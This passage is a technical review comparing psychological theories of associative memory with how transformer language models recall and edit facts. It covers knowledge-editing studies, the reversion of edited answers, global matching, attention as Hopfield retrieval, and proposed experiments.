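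Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, looked at the model's confidence instead of popularity. They measured the probability of the new answer before and after 2,000 edits, using three models and four editing methods. The less probable the new answer was at the start, the less probable it tended to be after the edit. The correlation was positive in all 12 combinations, but ranged from 0.06 for ROME on GPT-J to 0.64 for MEMIT on GPT-2 Large. In early tests, the probability of the old answer did not correlate significantly with editing results.

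This seems to contradict the idea that strong facts resist change, but the formula for choosing among competing chunks explains why such an effect would be hard to find. How far the new answer's activation has to rise depends only on its current probability, not on how the rest is divided among its rivals. If the old answer's probability goes from 30% to 90%, the share left for all other answers falls from 70% to 10%. If they all shrink in proportion, the new answer's activation has to rise by an additional 1.9 units. By comparison, a new answer that starts at one in a million has to rise 9.2 units more than one that starts at 1%. Differences in the new answers' plausibility can therefore easily hide the effect of the old answer's strength.

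Ge and colleagues also compared edits to specific facts, such as changing a British Shorthair from a cat to a dog, with edits to more general ones, such as changing a cat from an animal to a plant. The new answers in the general edits were less probable before editing. The general edits were less effective with MEMIT on both GPT-2 models and with ROME on the larger one, but not with either method on GPT-J or with fine-tuning on any model. "Cat" has more associations than "British Shorthair", as the prediction requires, but the new answers also differed in plausibility, so either difference could explain why the general edits were sometimes less effective.

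Exact training counts provide clearer support, though only for changes made in the prompt. *LMEnt* (2025) describes models trained on Wikipedia text in which the researchers had labelled every mention of an entity. They gave a 1-billion-parameter model prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and checked whether it continued with "Rome". The model gave the new answer most often when the subject and the old answer had rarely appeared together in training. It also gave the new answer more often for facts on which its answers had switched between right and wrong during training.

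The model switched to the new answer more readily when that answer had rarely appeared with the subject, which goes against the theory. If "France" already activates "Rome", then "Rome" should need less additional activation to become the answer. In contrast, Ge and colleagues found that more plausible answers tended to be easier to insert by editing the weights. Perhaps a strong association between France and Rome includes information about how they are related, which makes it harder to get the model to name Rome as the capital.

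Even if popular facts resist deliberate edits, they can be easy to damage by accident. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* describes fine-tuning four recent Qwen and Gemma models on false statements, such as "Lyon is the capital of France". The researchers then retested other facts that each model had known, up to five links from the altered facts in a graph of 432,562 facts. All four models were more likely to start getting a fact wrong if its answer was popular than if its answer was rare.

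Here, an answer is "popular" if many facts in the graph share it, as with "United States". This count correlates at only 0.41 with how often the answer's name appears in Wikipedia, and it doesn't measure how often the fact itself appears. The kind of question may also matter, since countries are the answer to many more questions than individual people are. The study is evidence against the idea that connections make a fact harder to overwrite, but it doesn't settle whether frequency does.

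### When the old answer returns

To test the second prediction, Ma and colleagues put text about the subject before the question, with any mention of the old answer removed. They also challenged the model's answer, in one version by suggesting the old one. Each cell in the table shows how often the new answer appeared in Llama 2 7B's output, then how often the old one did. For the last column, they left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt with some examples.

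| Prompt | ROME | MEMIT | New fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased question | 75% / 2% | 78% / 2% | 98% / 1% |
| Original question after related text | 56% / 26% | 81% / 15% | 93% / 8% |
| Challenge to the answer | 17% / 41% | 24% / 34% | 1% / 49% |

The middle row is the best evidence for the prediction, because the model can't copy the old answer from the related text. Length alone probably doesn't explain the effect. When the researchers added a passage about a random subject before the related text, the old answer appeared slightly less often, in 21% of responses with ROME and 12% with MEMIT. The last row is weaker evidence, since a model may change its answer just because someone disagrees with it.

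Conversation can have the same effect. For each of 50 successful edits, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 chat with the edited model about related topics. In 38% of the conversations, the edited model went back to the old answer. One edit had made Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, and the model's answers about this became confused after a discussion of his work as a biologist.

A cue with fewer associations should bring back the old answer more effectively. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) tested edits by placing sentences containing words associated with the fact before the question. Edits succeeded 88.0% of the time after common words, but only 72.7% after rare ones. This resembles a fan effect, although rare words may also be more informative about the old fact.

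Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, traced how an old answer returns in Llama 3 8B Instruct. When they put a Wikipedia summary of the old answer before the question, the model reverted to that answer in 55% of cases after editing with ROME and 73% after editing with AlphaEdit. These rates don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers had selected cases in which at least one editing method had already failed.

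In the early layers, the new answer still ranked above the old one at the subject's last token. The old answer overtook it in later layers, where certain attention heads brought the old answer to the end of the prompt. Removing these heads after ROME edits lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. But the heads could have been copying the old answer from the summary. Repeating the test with a summary of some other wrong answer would show how much of the effect comes from copying.

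*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) provides better evidence that the old facts survive. It describes undoing ROME edits by switching off a small set of a model's components. The researchers chose the set using a few edits, and it also recovered the original answers for other edited facts. A set chosen without those facts can't supply their answers, so the answers must still be in the model. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes recovering old answers with a learned prompt, without changing the weights. For these edits, competition is a better description than the weakening that Barnes and Underwood inferred in people.

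### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

If each fact were a single link, changing a fact would require finding its link. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best where a fact appears to be stored. They used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, then edited each one with ROME at nine layers.

Edit success depended very little on where causal tracing located a fact. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had placed there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

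Causal tracing may have been a poor guide to which edits would succeed partly because nearly all of them did. On average, ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But the researchers found much the same when they tested rephrased questions, other editing methods and GPT-2 XL. Knowing where causal tracing had located a fact hardly helped even when the aim was to erase it.

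Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. This agrees with Hochman and colleagues' finding that a model can often reach the same answer by more than one path. It would also explain how an old answer can return, because the edit adds a strong competing answer in one layer and leaves the old paths intact.

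The theory of spreading activation doesn't specify where in a model's weights a link should be, so these results don't refute it. But they weaken one argument for local links, because changing a fact by editing a layer doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

### How long new facts last

An edit also has to survive later training. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that models retain edited facts less well than facts from their original training. Base-level activation would explain this difference by saying that the original facts have been used far more often. The researchers instead suggest that the original facts last because the model learned them from varied wording and stored them across several layers.

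Resistance to forgetting also depends on how an editing method stores the fact. According to *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), fine-tuning removes more of AlphaEdit's edits than MEMIT's. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning can freely overwrite the unused directions in which AlphaEdit stores its changes. But after 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning on unrelated data raised the edits' success rate by 3.4 percentage points.

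Frequent exposure to a fact doesn't guarantee that a model will retain it. The model in LMEnt forgot some facts during stretches of training in which their subject and answer appeared together more than 1,000 times.

In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, an earlier study by the group that investigated priming after learning, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) taught models five absurd facts, such as that mammals came from Uranus 79 million years ago on a space toilet. For comparison, they wrote an ordinary text with the same unusual keywords and a version with the words in random order. They mixed these texts into the fine-tuning data for other tasks, then continued fine-tuning without them.

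The models retained the absurd facts for more than 10,000 further training steps and lost the ordinary and scrambled texts much faster. After only ten presentations of an absurd fact, the models could still predict some of its keywords 10,000 steps later. Most experiments used PaLM-8B, but absurd facts also lasted in models with 128 million to 24 billion parameters.

This doesn't contradict the prediction that established facts resist replacement, because the researchers measured how well a model could predict the keywords in the new text, not whether that text had replaced the old fact. A model could complete the sentence about Uranus and still answer "Earth" when asked in ordinary words where mammals evolved.

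The result contradicts a related expectation that the ordinary text would be the most durable of the three versions. All three had the same keywords, and equal practice should give them equal base levels. Existing associations should then help the model recall the ordinary text. Surprise can't fully explain the opposite result, because scrambled words are also hard to predict. With only five facts, some of the difference could also come from the particular sentences, since the ordinary versions had different openings and described different situations.

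Sun and colleagues' measurements of the weight changes suggest another possible explanation. The changes from learning an absurd fact were almost perpendicular to those from the fine-tuning task (cosine similarity 0.003), so later training had little effect on what the model had learned. If learning ordinary texts shifts the weights in directions that later training also changes, the model should forget those texts sooner. Measuring this overlap for all three versions would test the explanation.

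## Would another theory of memory explain the results better?

Spreading activation has needed several changes to fit transformers, including one-way links and a separate check for unfamiliar subjects. Other psychological theories explain priming and interference without spreading activation, and some of them are closer to how a transformer works.

### Global matching

In global matching theories, a person recognises something by comparing it with everything in memory at once. *Global Matching Models of Recognition Memory* (Clark and Gronlund, 1996) names two defining properties of these theories: they base recognition only on familiarity, and they combine multiple cues.

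A well-known example is MINERVA 2, which Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, describes in full. Every experience leaves its own trace, so reading a sentence twice leaves two traces instead of strengthening one. Each trace is a list of features with values of −1, 0 or +1. The item a person is tested on, called the probe, has the same form. Its similarity to trace i is

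S_i = Σ_j P_j T_ij / N

P_j is the value of feature j in the probe, T_ij is its value in the trace, and N is the number of features that are not zero in both. Identical items have a similarity of 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Familiarity is the sum of the cubed similarities:

I = Σ_i S_i³

Cubing makes close matches count for much more. Similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.512 and 0.008, a ratio of 64 to 1.

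For example, suppose half the features describe an object and half its location, and that different words are unrelated. A studied pair matches its own trace perfectly, which adds 1 to its familiarity. A trace that shares only the object or only the location has a similarity of 0.5 and adds 0.125. If both words have a fan of f, a studied pair has one full match and 2(f − 1) half matches, while a recombined foil has 2f half matches.

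| Fan of both words | Familiarity of a studied pair | Familiarity of a foil |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 5.75 | 5.00 |

If the threshold for answering "old" is 0.8, this memory recognizes every studied pair but starts to accept foils as the fan rises from 2 to 4. The gap between the two columns stays at 0.75, but studied pairs and foils become harder to tell apart as the fan grows, because real features overlap by chance and each additional half match adds random variation.

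### Does the fan result favour global matching?

GPT-4.1's false alarms rose with fan, while its hits did not. Cao and colleagues argue that this favours global matching, because ACT-R predicts weaker evidence for studied facts as fan grows. But elsewhere in the same paper, they describe the pattern as closely aligned with ACT-R.

The hit rates alone don't show which theory is right. In ACT-R, raising the fan of both cues from 1 to 20 lowers activation by ln(20), or 3.0 units. If a unit of activation equals a unit of log odds, as rational analysis suggests, the average score for studied pairs should have fallen from 6.6 to 3.6. A pair with that score still has a 97% chance of being called old, so hits would have stayed high under ACT-R too. The rise in the average score to 8.3 is better evidence against ACT-R.

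Even the scores may be close to a ceiling, since a score of 6.6 corresponds to a probability of 99.9%. As fan grew, the interquartile range of the scores narrowed from 3.0 to 2.2 for studied pairs but widened from 6.1 to 8.8 for foils. A ceiling could produce this narrowing and hide some harm from fan, although it wouldn't explain why the average rose. Repeating the experiment with a task hard enough to cause regular misses would leave room for the hit rate to fall.

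The simple version of MINERVA 2 doesn't fit the results exactly either. In the example, studied pairs and foils gain the same amount of familiarity, but GPT-4.1's scores rose 2.8 times as much for foils. If the scores depend on the logarithm of familiarity, the predicted ratio in the example is 1.7, which is closer to 2.8.

Cao and colleagues plan to fit both theories to the model's individual answers and compare the fits, but they have not yet done so. *Integrating word-form representations with global similarity computation in recognition memory* describes a suitable method, developed for human data. It raises each similarity to a power p and estimates p from the responses instead of fixing it at 3. With p at 9, each half match in our example would add only 0.002, and fan would hardly matter. Fitting p to GPT-4.1's scores would therefore show whether half matches are strong enough to explain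 its false alarms.

Two other results fit global matching. GPT-4.1's accuracy declined, with some fluctuations, as the list grew from 32 to 40 pairs, even when every pair used new words and fan stayed at 1. Global matching predicts this decline, but the fan equation doesn't. *Tracking induced forgetting across both strong and weak memory representations* explains that in global matching, each additional item adds variation to the total. False alarms also increased during the long fan experiment. Under global matching, each test question left another trace because it repeated the studied names, and these traces could make later foils more familiar.

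By the same logic, many global matching theories predict that repeating some items makes the others harder to recognise. Psychologists did not find this in people, and GPT-4.1 didn't show it either, although its test repeated only one fact. Some later theories avoid this prediction by assuming that a well-learned trace becomes less similar to other items.

The fan result counts against ACT-R's equation but not against every theory that includes spreading activation. In Reder and colleagues' model, familiar concepts also cause more false alarms, which could explain why GPT-4.1 accepted more foils.

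Link, Frassinelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Connection Between Associative Memory and Semantic Similarity*, repeated the fan experiment in Dutch with human participants, using fans of 2 and 4. The larger fan clearly lowered accuracy for studied sentences, but its effect on foils was less certain. Global matching may therefore describe GPT-4.1 better than it describes people in this task.

### Priming without spread

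Priming also has an explanation that doesn't involve spreading. *A Retrieval Theory of Priming in Memory* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 1988) proposes that people join the prime and the target into one compound cue and compare it with memory. In this theory, people recognise "ski" faster after "snow" because the combination is familiar, not because "snow" activated "ski" in advance.

In a simple version, we multiply the strengths with which the two words match each memory and add up the results. Suppose "snow" and "ski" both match the memories of snow and skiing with a strength of 1, and the memory of a table with a strength of 0.2. The pair then has a familiarity of 1 + 1 + 0.04 = 2.04. If "table" matches its own memory with a strength of 1 and the memories of snow and skiing with 0.2, then "table" and "ski" have a familiarity of only 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6.

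Compound-cue theory describes a transformer rather naturally, because the model predicts each word from the whole prompt at once. In semantic leakage, for example, "koalas" is part of the cue even when the question is about someone else. The additive account of recall is also compatible with compound cues, because when two heads each add to the logit of "Italy", their effects on its odds multiply. Evidence that a model adds up contributions therefore can't show whether activation spreads from separate cues or the cues act as a compound.

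Chains of associations distinguish the theories better. McKoon and Ratcliff (1992), in *Spreading activation versus compound cue accounts of priming*, point out that if activation spreads, priming should depend on the number and strength of the links between prime and target. Balesni and colleagues' models had learned both links of each invented chain perfectly, yet the final answer was hardly more probable than a wrong one. This favours the compound cue theory, because the two ends of each chain had never appeared together. But Yang and colleagues found that models sometimes activate an unmentioned singer from a song title and use the singer to answer, so a purely one-step theory is also incomplete.

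Another rival keeps the network but drops the idea that activation has to travel along a path. Bruza, Kitto and colleagues (2009), in *Extracting Spooky-activation-at-a-distance from Considerations of Entanglement*, compare two rules for how strongly studying a word activates it. In their example, the word has links of 0.2 and 0.1 to two associates, the first associate has a link of 0.6 to the second, and the second has a link of 0.7 back to the word. If activation spreads, only what returns to the word counts:

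(0.1 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.154

The other rule adds all four links, for a total of 1.6. Without the link back to the word, the first rule would give zero and this one 0.9. Researchers could test which rule fits a language model by training it on invented words with and without return links.

### Attention as a memory lookup

The Hopfield network, a neural network that stores patterns and retrieves them from partial or noisy cues, is the rival with the closest mathematical connection to transformers. Ororbia and Kelly (2023), in *A Neuro-mimetic Realization of the Common Model of Cognition via Hebbian Learning*, show that the original version and MINERVA 2 both retrieve a sum of all stored patterns, weighted by similarity to the cue. The original network uses the similarity itself as the weight, while MINERVA 2 raises it to a power. Modern Hopfield networks use an exponential of the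 similarity, which lets them store far more patterns before retrieval starts to mix them together.

In 2020, Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that one step of such a network has the same form as attention. If the stored patterns are x_i and the current cue is ξ, the update rule is

ξ_new = Σ_i p_i x_i, where p_i = e^(β x_i·ξ) / Σ_j e^(β x_j·ξ)

The weights p_i come from the softmax function, and β controls how strongly the network favours the best match. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) sets out the remaining steps. We replace the cue with an attention head's query q and the patterns in the exponents with its keys k_i, set β to 1/√d, where d is the length of these vectors, and multiply the result by the head's value matrix. This gives

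output = Σ_i p_i v_i, where p_i = e^(q·k_i/√d) / Σ_j e^(q·k_j/√d)

which is the standard equation for attention.

MINERVA 2's rule for recognition uses the total match as a measure of familiarity, whereas attention divides by the total, so its weights always add up to 1. Suppose a sentence scores 8 if it contains both words of the question and 4 if it contains one, and ignore all other sentences. A studied pair's own sentence then receives all of the attention at a fan of 1, 90% at a fan of 4 and 59% at a fan of 20. This decline resembles the weakening of links in ACT-R. A foil at a fan of 20 divides the attention equally among 40 sentences, and the weights would be the same if each sentence scored 8 instead of 4, so some other part of the model has to detect that no sentence contains both words.

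Testing single words is easier. According to *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025), attention concentrates on one position when the tested word was in the list and is nearly uniform when it wasn't. Language models may have used this difference to reject most or all of the critical lures in the false-memory test.

Gong studied the effect of dividing attention by training 300 very small transformers on the N-back task. With one attention layer and no residual stream, the models could detect a match only from where they attended, and their d′ fell from 2.67 to 2.15 as N rose from 1 to 6. The decline was smaller with sigmoid attention, whose weights don't have to sum to a fixed total, and disappeared when the models had a second layer and a residual stream. Large language models have many layers, so divided attention may not limit them in the same way.

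Spreading activation also differs from a single lookup because each step's output becomes the next step's input, as when activation passes from "lion" through "tiger" to "stripes". A Hopfield network can repeat its lookup, but if it stores the three concepts as separate patterns and starts near "lion", repetition only brings it closer to "lion". Dury (2026) makes this point in *Predictive Associative Memory* and proposes training a separate network to predict which memories occurred together. Applying that network repeatedly would act like spreading activation, but in tests Dury did not succeed in connecting separate episodes.

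A transformer falls between the two. Its values can differ from its keys, so a lookup can return something other than what it matched, and a later layer can use the result for another lookup. But each additional step needs a suitable later layer, and Biran and colleagues found this limit in two-step questions.

Attention matches other models of memory besides Hopfield networks. In *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, Bricken and Pehlevan (2021) show that attention approximates sparse distributed memory, a model from 1988, under certain conditions, and they confirmed that these conditions hold in GPT-2. *Transformers are Stateless Differentiable Neural Computers* (2026) proves that an attention layer is equivalent to a type of neural computer with an external memory. These results describe the same equation in different ways, so they can't show which theory of memory is right.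 They also concern recall from the prompt. For facts stored in the weights, the closest counterpart is a linear associative memory with no softmax, which Meng and colleagues use to describe MLP layers.

### Recalling what came next

Retrieved-context theories start from the order in which people recall a list. After recalling one word, people tend to recall a word they studied close to it, and more often the one that came after it than the one before. In the contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), each word becomes linked to a context that changes gradually:

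t_i = ρ t_(i−1) + β c_i

Here t_i is the context after word i, c_i is what that word contributes, β sets how fast the context changes, and ρ keeps the length of t_i at 1. With β at 0.7, ρ is about 0.71, so the last three words have weights of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.36 in the context, starting with the latest. Recalling a word also brings back the context in which the person studied it, and this context cues the next word.

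*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares the context maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model with induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If "cat table" appeared earlier in the prompt and the model reads "cat" again, an induction head attends to "table" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. In one form of this mechanism, a first head finds where "cat" appeared before and a second uses that position to find the following word. CMR also takes two steps, from the word to its old context and from that context to the next word.

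The researchers measured how much each head attended to the words around the earlier occurrence and fitted CMR to the results. Across 12 models, CMR's average error for the 20 heads with the strongest induction behaviour was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell-shaped curve with the same number of parameters. Like people, the heads favoured nearby words, especially later ones. In most of the models tested, removing the 10% of heads most like CMR reduced the benefit of earlier text more than removing random heads did.

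This is good evidence that CMR describes where these heads attend. It is weaker evidence that the heads work the way CMR does, because induction heads can also form by a different mechanism that doesn't match CMR. Li and colleagues caution that some other property of the heads could explain why removing them harms the model.

CMR explains things that ACT-R's fan equation doesn't address, such as why recall is easier forwards than backwards. It explains the fan result less well, because the studied pairs were in random order, so an object with a large fan had no consistent neighbours outside its own sentences. Retrieved context may therefore explain how a model continues a sequence, while a form of global matching may explain which pairs it accepts as familiar.

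### A shared environment

Perhaps none of these theories describes what happens inside a transformer. Any good predictor of text should reproduce the associations in that text, so similar behaviour in humans and models may show only that both learned from similar statistics.

Link and colleagues, for example, used skip-gram, an older method that gives each word a vector by learning which words appear near each other. The model has no network of links and no spreading. Apart from a constant, the product of two skip-gram vectors approximates the words' pointwise mutual information, which is the same quantity as associative strength in rational analysis. They trained the model on the sentences from the Dutch fan experiment, and the estimated strengths averaged 1.73 for a fan of 2 and 1.22 for a fan of 4. The difference of 0.51 is not far from the 0.69 that the fan formula predicts.

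The researchers also created fans from words that were merely similar, such as "admiral" and "colonel", with each word appearing in only one sentence. People took 1,854 milliseconds to respond when both words came from groups of two similar words, and 1,904 or 1,918 when one came from a group of four. The evidence for this difference was moderate, but counting the facts attached to each exact word predicts no difference. ACT-R could reproduce the effect if the researchers treated each dimension of a word's vector as a cue, although the skip-gram values predicted response times better.

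Defenders of rational analysis can accept most of this argument, because their theory can predict behaviour without specifying a mechanism. For example, *Parsing Model and a Rational Theory of Memory* explains that, with ACT-R's default settings, retrieval time is the inverse of the odds that a memory is needed. If the odds rise from 2 to 4, retrieval time should halve, whatever process retrieves the memory. A similar theory of transformers could use counts from a model's training text to predict which facts it will recall, even if the model contains no links.

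But good prediction can't explain every result in the same way. An ideal predictor would have made no mistakes about GPT-4.1's list, because the prompt contained all the studied pairs. It would also have correctly recalled Lu and Zhang's rare facts, which were always true in the training text, and answered reversed questions. A defender of the shared-statistics argument could reply that training on ordinary text might make a model more likely to answer "yes" when a question joins two names that appear often in that text. Still, we can learn more about a model's mechanism from errors that an ideal predictor would avoid than from the model's successes.

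### Experiments that would separate the theories

The most direct test for parametric recall would vary fan and frequency independently in the training data. Researchers could invent people with 1, 4 or 16 facts each and repeat every fact either 20 or 80 times. Under ACT-R, with half of the attention on the person's name, going from 1 fact to 16 lowers activation by 0.5 × ln(16), or 1.4 units. Repeating each fact four times as often should exactly offset that drop. Global matching instead predicts that the model will more often accept false combinations, such as one person's name with another's employer.

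This design needs a control, because a person with 16 facts also appears 16 times as often as a person with one. People in the control group should have one fact each, plus enough neutral mentions to make their names as common as those of the people with 16 facts. If the model recalls facts about both groups equally well, the familiarity of the name matters more than fan (the number of facts linked to a person).

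A similar test for the prompt would repeat the only fact about an object 20 times. In MINERVA 2 every repetition leaves a trace, so a foil made from two such facts would have 40 half matches and a familiarity of 5, the same as with a fan of 20. In ACT-R the fan is still 1, so false alarms should not rise. Researchers could also remove any general tendency to answer "old" by showing the model a studied pair beside a foil and asking which one was in the list. *All types of recognition errors are (at least partly) attributable to misleading memory evidence* describes using choices between two items to study people's errors. When new items resembled studied ones, false alarms came partly from misleading memories, not only from random variation in the decision.

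Researchers could test the theories further by blocking the model from attending to any sentence that shares just one word with the question. At a fan of 4, MINERVA 2 predicts that familiarity will fall from 1.75 to 1.00 for studied pairs and from 1.00 to zero for foils. If blocking the sentences removes them as competitors, ACT-R predicts that activation for studied pairs will rise by ln(4), or about 1.4. The blocking would have to start in the first layer and also apply between sentences, because information from a blocked sentence might otherwise reach the question through another sentence.

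For facts stored in the weights, researchers could take four facts about a person and remove the information about three of them from the internal vector for that person's name. The fourth should become easier to recall if the facts compete for a fixed amount of activation, but no easier or harder if each fact contributes separately. Removing a random part of the vector of the same size would show how much of any change comes from disturbing the vector. Editing the weights would be a poor substitute, because editing one fact often damages others about the same subject.

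Testing for spread itself requires a chain of two learned facts, such as Russ's marriage to Hay and Hay's birth in Showing. While the model reads "Russ", the researchers could strengthen its representation of Hay by different amounts and measure the probability of "Showing". If activation spreads, that probability should rise smoothly, and faster when the model has had more training on the second fact. If strengthening Hay raises the probability only in early layers, the obstacle is that the model normally retrieves Hay after the layers that could recall Hay's birthplace. If strengthening Hay has no effect in any layer, but the written word "Hay" does raise the probability, the model probably represents Hay differently as an answer and as a cue.
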